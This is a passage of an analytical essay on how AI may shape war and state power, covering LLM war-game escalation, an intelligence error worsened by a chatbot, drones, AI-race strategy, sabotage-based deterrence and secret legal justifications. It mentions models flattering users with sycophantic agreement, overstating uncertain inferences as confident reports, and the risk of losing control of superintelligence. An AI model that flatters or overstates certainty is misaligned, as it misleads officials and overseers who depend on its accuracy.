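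The models also often recommended less escalation for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain in comparable situations. An American official who used such a model to choose a response might get more belligerent advice than a Chinese official in the same position. If the American also used it to predict China's response, it might underestimate how far China would escalate. The benchmark's multiple-choice questions do not measure whether either official would follow the advice, and they have no agreed correct answers. A forceful response is sometimes the safer one, as Jervis's example of British policy towards Hitler suggests.

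War-game results change easily with the model or the instructions, which weakens the claim that AI has a built-in preference for war. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), Sebastian Elbaum and Jonathan Panter repeated Rivera and colleagues' war game with two simple, non-technical changes, and escalation fell substantially. Payne found an equally large effect in the opposite direction. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a time limit and lost all of them. When it knew which turn would be the last, it escalated much more and won 75 per cent of its games.

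An agency that wants cautious advice can write its instructions accordingly and test them. But in real crises, officials face deadlines and write prompts in a hurry. An office could also describe the situation in a particular way to get a case for attacking.

### Threat inflation without AI

Governments received dangerous advice long before chatbots existed. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies completed a joint estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes in less than three weeks. They judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Unless it was stopped, they wrote, it would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade. The United States invaded in March 2003. Investigators who then searched the country found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

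This was threat inflation, or stating a danger as greater or more certain than the evidence allows. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 2004 that most of the estimate's main judgements either overstated the underlying intelligence or were not supported by it. It criticised analysts for "layering", or basing new judgements on earlier ones without carrying over the doubts. If three assumptions are each 80 per cent likely and independent, all three are true only about half the time. An analyst who treats each one as settled will be much too certain of a conclusion that depends on all three.

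Some of the mistakes about Iraq closely resemble the one about the Chinese ship. CIA analysts believed that aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. Energy Department experts, who knew more about centrifuges, thought the tubes unsuitable, and Iraq turned out to want them for conventional rockets. The claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories came mainly from one defector, codenamed Curveball, who had invented it. American agencies circulated almost 100 reports from him, all in the usual format, and readers could easily mistake the reports for a large body of evidence.

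The classified estimate recorded objections from the State Department's intelligence bureau, which did not think the evidence showed a revived nuclear weapons programme. An unclassified version published the same month left out much of this disagreement and many phrases such as "we judge". People removed these signs of doubt by hand in 2002, and AI apparently did the same for the analyst in 2026 when it turned an uncertain inference into a confident official document.

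The near miss of 2026 doesn't show that AI made this kind of mistake possible, because American intelligence had been wrong about a Chinese ship's cargo before. In 1993 the United States accused the *Yinhe*, a Chinese container ship, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. US forces shadowed it for weeks before Saudi and American inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none of the chemicals. Washington refused to apologise, and China still resented the episode years later.

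AI may have reduced the number of people it takes to produce a mistaken intelligence report. Several agencies worked on the Iraq estimate, and the full text included written objections from some of their experts. The *Yinhe* affair lasted long enough for diplomats to arrange an inspection. In 2026 one analyst with a chatbot seems to have been able to produce a report that sent aircraft into the air. One of CNN's sources said, "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster". If fewer colleagues read a draft before it circulates, experts have fewer chances to catch a mistake such as a misidentified rocket tube.

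A better test of the amplification claim would compare how often intelligence reports contained serious errors before and after analysts began to use AI. Nobody has published those figures. The inspectors general could produce them by checking a random sample of reports from both periods against their sources. They would also have to account for volume, since AI lets analysts write more reports. If the error rate halved while the number of reports tripled, officials would still receive 50 per cent more reports with serious errors.

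### Advice that pleases and advice that restrains

Leaders sometimes decide before they receive advice. In August 2002, weeks before US intelligence agencies finished their estimate on Iraq, Vice President Dick Cheney said publicly that there was "no doubt" Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction. A 2005 commission on the intelligence failure found no evidence that political pressure had changed analysts' judgements, but thought they had worked in a climate that did not encourage scepticism.

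Language models could make agreement easier to get. The Cipher Brief's three officers cite research that found sycophancy, or affirming a user's beliefs even when they are inaccurate, in all eleven leading models it examined. Developers train models partly on people's ratings, and people tend to rate agreeable answers more highly. *Spies Adopt AI But Doubts Arise About Its Reliability* describes a Princeton study in which sycophantic AI gave people false confidence and reinforced their existing beliefs. A human adviser may also flatter a president, but the president has to ask him in person and may find that he disagrees.

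Trump reportedly spent hours using xAI's chatbot Grok during a meeting with Elon Musk in December 2025. The Korea Times reports that he asked how Venezuelans might react if American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, and that Grok replied that many would welcome his downfall. American forces seized Maduro weeks later. Grok's answer may have been accurate, and no evidence has emerged that it influenced the decision. If Trump already favoured the operation, the answer could have made him more confident without giving him a new reason to proceed. Raskin and Garcia want the records, which might show how he phrased the question and whether he also asked what could go wrong.

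Models sometimes advise against force, too. Futurism's *Strike One* reports that a chatbot available to the US military called an order to kill two survivors of an attack "unambiguously illegal" and said that service members would have to disobey it. The claim first appeared in an anonymous Reddit post, and a journalist then found one unnamed military source who had received a similar answer. This evidence is weak, and a differently worded question might have produced a different answer. But a junior officer who would hesitate to question an order in front of a superior can ask a chatbot about it in private.

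AI might also catch the kind of error that misled the agencies in 2002. A model could trace each claim in a draft to its original source and show that dozens of reports came from one defector. It could also compare a summary with the classified text and list every doubt the summary left out. In the case of the Chinese ship, a second system could have checked the finished report against the manifest before the report circulated.

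Using a second AI system to check the first helps little if both make the same mistakes. Suppose each misses one serious error in ten. If their failures are independent, both will miss only one in a hundred. If they share training data and tend to fail on the same documents, both may miss nearly one in ten, while the analyst believes the report has passed two independent reviews. An agency can reduce this risk by having a person who has not seen the AI's conclusion read the original documents, but that takes time the military hoped to save by using AI.

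## Expansion abroad: cheaper force and the pursuit of a decisive lead

A chatbot's mistake can push a government into a conflict it did not want, but AI could also give governments more reasons to seek conflict. It might make force cheaper to use, enrich groups that profit from an assertive foreign policy, or persuade leaders that the first country with vastly superior AI will rule the rest. A state can also expand its control without annexing land, for example by bombing another state until it abandons a weapons programme.

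### Who pays for a war

*Perpetual Peace* (Kant, 1795) gives the best-known reason to think that wars will be more frequent when they require less sacrifice. In a republic, by which Kant meant a representative government with separate powers, war needs the citizens' consent. They will hesitate to give it, because they would have to do the fighting, pay for it, repair the damage and live with the debt. A ruler who treats the state as his property loses none of his banquets, hunts or country houses by going to war, so he can decide on it "as on a pleasure party".

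Uncrewed weapons spare citizens from fighting, but citizens still have to pay for the war. Kant thought governments could postpone that payment by borrowing. He wanted to forbid them to borrow for their rivalries with other states, because credit made wars easy to start and would eventually end in bankruptcy. A state that fights with drones and borrowed money asks very little of its citizens during the war.

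In a series of experiments for *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018), James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke found that drones had important but complex effects on Americans' support for military action. Much depends on what the drone replaces. Using drones instead of infantry keeps many soldiers out of danger, but using them instead of piloted bombers may change little, since NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999 without a combat death on its own side.

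Strikes became more frequent as drones spread. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British news organisation, counted 57 American strikes in Pakistan, Somalia and Yemen under George W. Bush and 563, mostly by drones, under Barack Obama. Some of the strikes under Obama probably replaced raids by soldiers or attacks by piloted aircraft. In Pakistan, strikes fell from more than 100 in 2010 to three in 2016. Drones had not become scarcer or more expensive over that period, so policy determined the size of the campaign that cheaper force had made possible.

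Remote weapons can also affect whether a government asks for consent. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 limits how long a president can continue "hostilities" that Congress has not authorised, normally to 60 days. In June 2011, after the bombing of Libya had passed that limit, Obama's administration argued that the operation did not amount to hostilities, partly because it involved no American ground troops or casualties. On this reading, a president needs less consent the safer a war is for Americans, which undermines both halves of Kant's argument.

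Drones seem to make the resulting confrontations less dangerous. *Wargame of Drones* (2022), by the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg, describes games in which players retaliated less forcefully for the loss of an aircraft if it had no crew. In *The Remote Revolution* (2025), he argues that drones lead states to launch more operations but make those operations less likely to escalate.

States have sometimes responded to drone incidents with restraint. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, Trump approved a strike and then called it off, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. In September 2025 about 20 Russian drones entered Poland. NATO aircraft shot some of them down, and no ally struck Russia in return. But drones did not contain the crisis between India and Pakistan in May 2025, which had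 other causes. The two countries sent large numbers of drones against each other, and within days they were firing missiles at each other's air bases.

Drones could lead to both fewer wars and more expansion. If they doubled the number of operations but cut the chance of each becoming a war by two-thirds, there would be a third fewer wars but twice as many armed intrusions into other countries. AI would strengthen both effects, because most military drones still need trained operators and a radio link. Software that could fly and aim without them would let a state send out more aircraft than it has people to control.

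### Groups that gain from expansion

Kant assumed that the people who pay for a war have some control over it. Jack Snyder, an American political scientist, argued in *Myths of Empire* (1991) that domestic politics explains why great powers so often expand until they have provoked a coalition against themselves and lost more than they gained. In his account, the benefits of expansion go to a few groups, such as a navy, its shipbuilders or merchants with colonial interests, which therefore have good reason to organise. The costs are spread over all taxpayers, so each pays too little to have good reason to do the same.

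These groups also engage in what Snyder calls logrolling. Each supports the others' projects in return for support for its own, so the state takes on more commitments than any single group wanted. To persuade everyone else, they present their projects as necessary for security. They typically claim that one small defeat will make allies fall like dominoes, that attack is the best defence, and that threats make rivals back down. Leaders may come to believe these myths, or find that they have repeated them too often to change course.

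Germany before 1914 is Snyder's clearest example. Its landowners wanted tariffs on grain, which hurt Russian exporters. Its navy and heavy industry wanted a battle fleet, which alarmed Britain. Satisfying both groups gave Germany two powerful opponents. Snyder expected such bargains to be worst where a few interest groups shared power, as in imperial Germany and Japan, and milder in democracies, where the people these policies hurt can vote.

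Defence technology firms meet some of Snyder's conditions. Their gains are concentrated, they understand their products better than most legislators do, and they have unusual access to government. In June 2025 the US Army made executives from Palantir, Meta and OpenAI part-time officers to advise it on technology. Officials and companies also promote the idea of an AI race, which works much like one of Snyder's myths.

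AI companies' interest in expansion is harder to find. A drone manufacturer profits from selling drones, and it may do as well in a long, tense peace as in a conquest. The companies' interests also conflict, for example over chip sales to China. Snyder's theory would fit better if AI companies were pressing for control over foreign minerals, energy or chip factories.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a well-known American proposal, urged the United States to manufacture more drones and AI chips at home. That advice suits the business interests of Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google who has invested in military drones, and Alexandr Wang, who was then running Scale AI, a Pentagon contractor. But the three men also opposed a government crash programme to build superintelligence, because they expected China to treat it as a bid for world domination and respond.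 For now, Snyder's theory explains the pressure to buy AI weapons better than it explains any pressure to conquer with them.

In China, state-owned companies build most major weapons, and lobbying happens inside the Communist Party, where outsiders can't follow it. So it is hard to tell whether Chinese policy results from such bargains or from a leadership strong enough to refuse them.

### Why a lead might be decisive

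A state could also expand because it believes that one country will soon dominate all the others and wants to be that country. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of dominance. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could overpower others with cyberweapons or advanced drones but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. With a "strategic monopoly", it could also neutralise those weapons, perhaps by finding every submarine and mobile launcher or by building a near-perfect missile defence, and so control the other states' fate. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a country with sole control of superintelligence to the Spanish conquerors of the Aztec empire, because superintelligence could speed up every later military invention.

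The usual route to such a lead is automated AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of a program that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would take a year, and a rival that started a few months behind could end up years behind. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) adds that the jump would have to be sudden, because others would have time to catch up or interfere if the leader pulled ahead gradually.

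Rivals who expect such a jump have a motive for preventive attack, attacking now to stop another state from becoming stronger later. Kant described the same temptation with money. He wrote that other states regard a prince's growing treasure as a threat of war and would be driven to attack early if it were not so hard to learn how large the treasure was.

A simple calculation shows what the decision depends on. Suppose a leader considers losing the race as bad as a major war. Let p be the probability that the rival will otherwise gain a decisive lead, s the probability that an attack would prevent this, and w the probability that the attack would start a major war. Attacking reduces the expected harm only if

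p × s > w.

If p is 20 per cent and s is 50 per cent, the attack makes sense only if the risk of war is below 10 per cent. A bombing raid on a nuclear power would rarely meet that condition. An untraceable cyberattack might meet it even if the attack would probably fail, so secret sabotage is much more likely than open war.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues believe this temptation could keep the peace. In mutual assured destruction, nuclear powers refrain from attacking each other because each could destroy the other in return. By analogy, they propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which no state dares to make a bid for dominance through AI because rivals would sabotage the project before it was finished. Their ladder of possible measures runs as follows:

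1. Spying on the developer's messages, staff and buildings.
2. Covert sabotage, in which hackers or insiders corrupt training data, damage the model or make chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

They argue that this situation already exists because sabotage is relatively easy. Developers cannot defend above-ground data centres from hypersonic missiles. Underground data centres would take three to five times as long to build, could cost several hundred billion dollars, and would still be vulnerable to insiders. Training a large model is also unpredictable even without interference, so sabotage can be mistaken for an ordinary fault.

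That last advantage makes deterrence harder. A developer who blames a failed training run on a software fault loses time but does not learn that a rival will punish the next attempt. But if the saboteur reveals what it did, the victim can repair the weakness and may feel obliged to retaliate.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a critique by a RAND researcher, argues that without nuclear weapons, neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland. Their intelligence about each other's progress is also unlikely to be reliable enough to justify a war, and there is no obvious threshold for attacking. Nuclear deterrence has a clearer threshold because satellites can detect a missile launch, whereas under MAIM, states would have to agree on how much progress is too much while both were improving their models every month.

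Sabotage also tends to delay a programme rather than end it. Stuxnet, the computer worm that Hendrycks and colleagues use as a precedent, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran later installed many more. A state that relied on sabotage would have to repeat it. If each attack had a 5 per cent chance of starting a war, ten attacks would together have about a 40 per cent chance. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the standoff would only postpone superintelligence and could not last for decades.

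RAND researchers also disagree about vulnerability with Hendrycks and colleagues, who want states to agree not to fortify their data centres because a state that could no longer be stopped might make a bid for dominance. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the American AI industry more resilient. Resilience lowers s in the calculation above, so rivals have less to gain by attacking. Which advice is better depends on whether one fears a bid for dominance more than an attack on a vulnerable state.

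### The Manhattan trap

Some Americans want a national project modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach superintelligence first. Katzke and Futerman accept two of their assumptions, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments know it, but argue that these make racing self-defeating. By that logic, Beijing has as much reason to fear an American project as Washington has to fear a Chinese one, and perhaps reason to attack it. American statements may add to that fear. Katzke and Futerman cite Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who in 2024 called for democracies to use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and hoped for an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

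Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might avoid this danger and think each would fail. If China did not realise what superintelligence could do, it would not be racing, and the United States would not need to race either. If the United States tried to hide the project, its demand for chips, power and scientists would probably reveal it. If China thought it could win, it would have no reason to attack, but the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

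Guarding against theft poses a similar dilemma. An expensive American lead may vanish if Chinese spies can copy the models. But if security is good enough to keep spies out, attack becomes the only way to stop the project, and concentrating the work in one guarded place makes it an easier target. Theft could therefore keep the peace by making leads too short to fight over. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a 2025 collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Karl Mueller of RAND adds that China might be content to follow closely behind, let Americans make the discoveries, and put those discoveries to better use. Attacking American laboratories would then damage China's own source of ideas.

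Even if no rival attacked, the winner might lose control of its system, or the few people in charge of it might gain unchecked power at home. Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state prefers mutual restraint to any other outcome. In their numerical example, a state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. With these values, holding back has a higher expected payoff than racing if the state believes there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will hold back too.

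The conclusion depends heavily on the value of winning. If racing alone were worth 9, a state would need to be more than 50 per cent confident of the other's restraint to hold back. If it were worth more than 10, the state would race whatever the other did. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that leaders will see the contest that way, since only the winner would gain supremacy but everyone would share the risk of extinction. It calls the result a "suicide region", where both governments know the technology is unsafe and race anyway.

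Katzke and Futerman's example shows how a cautious government could decide to build superintelligence. The government believes it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of the system. But it also believes there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America holds back, and it considers that outcome just as bad. To change its mind, it would need evidence that the chance of a Chinese project was below 10 per cent.

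### How likely a preventive attack is

In RAND's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash set out the conditions that would push states towards attack. A second RAND publication, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reports their findings for three scenarios. They find that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that an attack is relatively more likely to come from a state that already has artificial general intelligence (AGI) and wants to remain the only one than from a state trying to stop a rival from getting it first. One plausible reason is that the leader would know the technology worked and could use it in the attack, while a state that was behind would be risking war over something nobody had yet demonstrated.

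The nuclear age supports the low estimate. The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that even Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive strikes on the Soviet Union, and that American officials in the early 1960s seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Neither attack took place. Israel did bomb reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007, but unlike China and the United States today, neither country could respond with nuclear weapons.

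A leader also has to believe in the threat. Rendall and colleagues note that superintelligence remains theoretical and that policymakers may dismiss it as science fiction. A government seems unlikely to start a nuclear crisis to stop scientists from doing apparently harmless computer work. Rendall and colleagues think this could change if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself, and they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

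*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants had to advise the American government on AGI. Those who expected the first state with AGI to gain a large advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. RAND's work on preventive attack also implies, as the newsletter Import AI pointed out, that officials who learn how powerful AI might become could become more willing to use force. All these exercises and scenarios are American. Chinese leaders have not said publicly what AI development they would consider worth a war.

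### Whether nuclear deterrence would survive

The case for a decisive lead is weakest where it concerns nuclear weapons. James Fearon, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that AGI is very unlikely to let one state disarm another. A state with nuclear weapons can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make an invasion extremely dangerous, and would still do so if AI gave the invader a vast economic lead.

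To escape retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores almost simultaneously. Thousands of sensors, missiles and human actions would all have to work. If the attack took 1,000 independent steps and each were 99.9 per cent reliable, they would all succeed only 37 per cent of the time. Better software could improve the plan, but the attacker still could not rehearse it under real conditions.

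The defender can also make the attacker's task harder by deploying decoys, choosing routes at random, or putting missile submarines in large inland lakes, where hunters cannot reach them. Against a perfect missile shield, it could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's country, as traffickers smuggle drugs. Fearon concedes that his argument fails if AI can do anything imaginable, such as control a leader's mind, but in that case no policy would help much. Rendall and colleagues are less confident that people can judge the limits of what AI could do, and compare the attempt to gorillas speculating about how humans might defeat them.

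Fearon does expect new dangers. Improvements in finding and hitting targets could set off another nuclear build-up, and in a crisis each side might fear the other was about to strike first. AI could also help a state take territory from a country without nuclear weapons, or marginal territory that a nuclear power would not risk its cities to defend. He mentions Azerbaijan, whose drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. On balance he expects AI to favour defenders, because attackers must cross open ground in view of the defenders' sensors.

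If he is right, a lead in AI threatens weak states much more than great powers. "Subnuclear dominance" would be enough to coerce a government with no nuclear weapons and no committed nuclear ally, and it requires neither superintelligence nor a sudden jump in capability.

### AI in the Iran war

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 was a conflict of this kind, because Trump was using force to control another state's decisions. He said he was acting to remove imminent threats from the Iranian government, including its missiles and nuclear ambitions, and urged Iranians to take over their government.

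The military's use of AI is unusually well documented. The Washington Post reported in March 2026 that Maven, Palantir's targeting system, which uses Anthropic's Claude, had suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. American forces hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said that AI could do in seconds what had taken hours or days, and that people would always decide what to shoot.

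None of this means that AI caused the war. The dispute over Iran's nuclear programme is older than large language models, and the United States had already bombed Iran's main nuclear sites in June 2025, after American specialists had studied one of them, Fordow, for about 15 years. Trump's stated reasons for the war had nothing to do with an AI race. Without Maven, the military would probably have attacked fewer targets on the first day, but it had the aircraft and missiles to attack anyway.

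Kant's check failed because the president did not need the citizens' consent, not because Americans thought the war would be painless. Congress had not authorised the attack, and in a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken as it began, only about one in four Americans approved of the strikes. Making war less burdensome for citizens would have changed little. Cheap drones in fact increased the stronger side's losses, and early in the fighting an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers in Kuwait. Amazon also reported that drone strikes had damaged its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. This supports Hendrycks and colleagues' point about how exposed such buildings are, although no one appears to have been trying to stop an AI project there.

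AI could still have influenced the decision in a less visible way. If planners told Trump that rapid targeting would make the war short, he may have underestimated the risk. His briefings from the weeks before the attack would show whether they told him this, but the government has not published them.

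## Powers taken first and justified afterwards

Once American bombs were falling on Iran in February 2026, Congress could only debate a war it had not authorised. Kant thought this order suited rulers very well. *On the Opposition Between Morality and Politics with Respect to Perpetual Peace*, an appendix to his *Perpetual Peace*, lists the maxims that unscrupulous politicians follow but do not admit to, including *fac et excusa*, "act first and excuse it later". Kant argued that a ruler who explains himself beforehand has to wait while others weigh his arguments and object. If he has already acted, his boldness suggests that he believed he was right, and people find his success more persuasive than an argument. He has the least trouble when he also makes the law, since his subjects must then obey without arguing.

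Another maxim is *si fecisti, nega*, "if you did it, deny it", by which Kant meant denying that it was your fault. A ruler who has driven his people to revolt blames their obstinacy. One who has conquered a neighbour blames human nature and says that the neighbour would otherwise have conquered him. Herz later used similar reasoning to explain why frightened states arm, so a government that argues this way may be sincerely afraid or may be using fear as a pretext.

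Kant also proposed a way to recognise injustice in advance. According to him, an action is unjust if announcing the principle behind it would make everyone resist and so defeat its purpose. For example, a state that declared it would attack any neighbour that grew too strong would prompt strong neighbours to attack first. The test applies to principles, so it allows operational secrecy. Police can announce that they raid houses when a judge has issued a warrant, while keeping the hour of each raid secret.

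Kant saw that a principle can pass the publicity test and still be unjust, because a state with overwhelming power has no need to hide its plans. The test is therefore most useful against governments that depend on other people's cooperation, and least useful against the kind of state that a decisive lead in AI might create.

### When the reasons existed

People often call any late explanation a cover-up, but governments give reasons in at least four ways.

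| | When officials formed the reasons | What outsiders see |
|---|---|---|
| **Published reasons** | Before acting | A public case that they can challenge in time |
| **Secret reasons** | Before acting | Nothing, until a leak or a release |
| **Invented reasons** | After acting | A defence that nobody relied on when deciding |
| **Honest later review** | After acting, as a new judgement | An admission of what went right or wrong |

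If a president decides on an attack and then looks for a lawyer who will approve it, the lawyer's memo is a pretext even if she finishes it a week before the attack. To judge whether the reasons are genuine, it is more useful to ask whether a different answer from the lawyer would have changed the decision than to check the date on the memo. An invented reason may still be correct, since a programme can turn out to be lawful on grounds that nobody had considered when it began. But by the time those grounds are found, objectors have lost their chance to stop it.

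### The ratchet

Late justification matters more if governments keep the powers they take. The American economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that they usually keep some. In a war or depression, the public demands action and the government expands. When the emergency ends, the government gives up many of its new powers but keeps more than it would have had without the crisis. New agencies have staff and clients who defend them, courts have approved things they used to forbid, and citizens have got used to the change. The next government also inherits the statutes. In 1917 Congress let the president control dealings in gold and foreign currency because of the war with Germany. In 1933 Franklin Roosevelt used the same law to close every bank in the country.

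A government can accumulate power even if it gives up most of what it gains in each emergency. If each emergency adds 50 units of power and the government later gives up 40, it keeps 10. After five emergencies it has gained 50 units, as much as if it had kept everything from one of them, although each retreat looked generous at the time.

The main difficulty with Higgs's theory is knowing how much government would have grown without crises. Government also grew in Sweden, which stayed out of both world wars, so some of the American growth that Higgs attributes to crises would probably have happened anyway. Some emergency powers have disappeared entirely. The United States closed its wartime censorship office in 1945 and ended food rationing soon afterwards. The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule object that Americans have more civil liberties than they did a century ago, despite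 many emergencies, and that nobody has explained why powers should be easier to expand than to reduce. A government may also keep a power because the crisis showed that it was useful. Higgs's theory is more convincing about particular powers, whose history can be traced, than about the overall size of the state.

### Warrantless wiretapping after 2001

One such power is the US government's ability to listen to its citizens' international calls. After the Church Committee exposed decades of spying on Americans, Congress restricted this power in 1978 by requiring intelligence agencies to get an order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. On 4 October 2001, three weeks after the attacks of 11 September, President George W. Bush secretly authorised the National Security Agency (NSA) to collect some international calls and emails without a court order. The agency also gathered records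 of Americans' phone calls and internet use in bulk.

John Yoo, a lawyer in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, wrote the first opinion that directly addressed the programme. It was dated 2 November, four weeks after Bush's order, although he had analysed a hypothetical programme earlier. He argued that Congress could not restrict the president's power to conduct such searches for national security. Five inspectors general later reported that nobody else in Yoo's office, including his superior, knew of the programme. They also noted that he left out the Supreme Court's leading case on presidential power in wartime, and a clause in the 1978 law that allowed surveillance without a court order for only 15 days after a declaration of war. A colleague allowed to read the draft would probably have noticed both omissions.

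In late 2003 the office's new head, Jack Goldsmith, reviewed Yoo's work and found it badly flawed. The following March, the Justice Department refused to certify part of the programme. The White House renewed it anyway, and several senior officials, including the director of the FBI, prepared to resign. Bush then changed the programme. In May 2004, two and a half years after the surveillance began, Goldsmith gave the programme a different legal basis, arguing that Congress had implicitly allowed the wiretaps in 2001 when it authorised force against those responsible for the attacks.

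The *New York Times* exposed the wiretaps in December 2005, after holding the story for about a year at the government's request. Attorney General Alberto Gonzales said the administration had not asked Congress to change the law because members had advised that this would be difficult, if not impossible. Kant had identified this disadvantage of arguing for a power before taking it. The next month the Justice Department published a 42-page defence, which relied mainly on the argument from 2004.

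Customers then brought about 40 lawsuits against telephone companies that had helped. Congress ended most of them in July 2008 by granting the companies retroactive immunity. The attorney general had only to certify, for example, that a company had received written assurances that the president had authorised the surveillance and that officials considered it lawful, and judges did not have to decide whether the surveillance had been lawful. The same law created Section 702, which lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad, including their exchanges with Americans, without a warrant for each target. Bush had defended the original wiretaps as aimed at al-Qaeda and its associates, but Section 702 covers foreign intelligence in general, so Congress legalised broader surveillance than he had acknowledged.

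The surveillance court approved the bulk collection of phone records in 2006, but its judges did not write a full explanation of why it was legal until August 2013, two months after Edward Snowden exposed it. An oversight board found no case in which the records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In May 2015 an appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised the programme, and Congress ended it in June. The NSA gave up a narrower replacement in 2019. But Congress renewed Section 702 in 2012, 2018 and 2024.

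The amplification claim assumes that secrecy, expansion and late justification feed one another, and this history supports parts of that premise. Secrecy protected a weak legal opinion from lawyers who would have criticised it. The expansion drew in companies that then needed legal protection from their own customers, and the law that protected them also widened the government's powers. However, lawyers interrupted the cycle in 2004, while the programme was still secret, and Congress debated the 2008 law in public. The fear behind the programme also came from an attack that killed nearly 3,000 people, so secrecy alone cannot explain how far the programme went.

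Similarly, Britain's intelligence agencies collected communications data in bulk for more than a decade before the government admitted it in November 2015. A tribunal ruled in October 2016 that the collection had been unlawful until that admission. The next month, Parliament passed a law authorising bulk collection.

### The boat strikes

The Office of Legal Counsel has since written another secret opinion defending a power that the government had already used. On 2 September 2025 American forces attacked a boat in the Caribbean that they said belonged to drug traffickers. By 30 September 2026 they had carried out 70 such strikes there and in the eastern Pacific, killing at least 234 people, according to Common Dreams' *Federal Judge Rejects Trump's Rationale for Hiding Memo*. Congress had not authorised the campaign. No public evidence indicates that AI chose the targets or helped draft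 the opinion, so the case suggests that governments can use force first and justify it afterwards without AI.

The opinion is dated 5 September, three days after the first strike. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and two other groups have sued to obtain it. Their lawyers argue that it merely recorded a decision already made, citing a Pentagon lawyer's testimony that an interagency working group of lawyers produced it (Stein, Kaufman and colleagues, 2026, *Memorandum of Law in Support of Plaintiffs’ Cross-Motion for Summary Judgment*). The government replies, as they acknowledge, that the president's advisers requested the opinion for his decision (Stein, Kaufman and colleagues, 2026, *Reply Memorandum of Law in Support of Plaintiffs’ Cross-Motion for Summary Judgment*). Both sides have a stake in whether the opinion came before the decision, because one of the privileges the government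 claimed covers only advice given beforehand.

The evidence suggests that lawyers had worked out at least some of their reasons before the first strike. Washington Examiner's *DOJ memo says US troops safe from prosecution over smuggling boat strikes* relays a report that the administration sought the opinion in July. Three officials told The Intercept (2025) that the office had produced it that summer, while senior military and civilian lawyers were questioning whether the proposed strikes were legal. A late date is not unusual. The office dated its opinion on the April 2018 American air strikes in Syria seven weeks after them, and said in it that it was recording advice it had given beforehand. The written reasons came before every boat strike after 5 September 2025, and the government kept them secret.

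Those reasons seem to have done more to protect the people carrying out the strikes than to decide whether the strikes should happen. Reuters' *DOJ drafts legal opinion backing immunity for US troops* (2025) cites three sources who said the opinion made clear that military personnel were immune from prosecution. *The Venezuela Boat Strikes and the Justice Department's Golden Shield*, from the newsletter Executive Functions, calls such opinions a "golden shield". Consulting a lawyer in advance does not ensure restraint, either. Two men survived the first attack and clung to the wreck. According to *U.S. Military Killed Boat Strike Survivors for Not Surrendering Correctly* (Turse, 2025), Admiral Frank Bradley sought advice from his command's top lawyer before ordering the second strike, which killed them.

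The public may have heard a different argument from the one the lawyers used. According to MS NOW's *Secret memo, public strikes*, a White House official said that each boat belonged to a terrorist organisation and carried drugs that could kill Americans. Raw Story's *‘Significant problem’*, citing the *Guardian*, reports that the legal opinion treats the strikes as collective self-defence on behalf of allies such as Mexico and Colombia. Representative Jim Himes, who has read the opinion, said it depends on the idea of an armed conflict with the cartels.

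Kant's publicity test gives a mixed result here. The government posts videos of the strikes, and Trump boasted to the United Nations in September 2026 that "we don't waste our time" taking such cases to court. A weaker state would hardly dare to say so. Yet the administration conceals its legal theory and the list of groups it considers itself free to attack. Kant also observed that politicians who evade the law still show it respect by inventing pretexts, and doing so hurt the administration in court. Because officials kept citing the legal opinion on the strikes in public, Judge Paul Engelmayer found that the Pentagon had treated it as its "effective law and policy" (quoted in ACLU, *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale for Keeping Boat Strikes Memo*, 2026).

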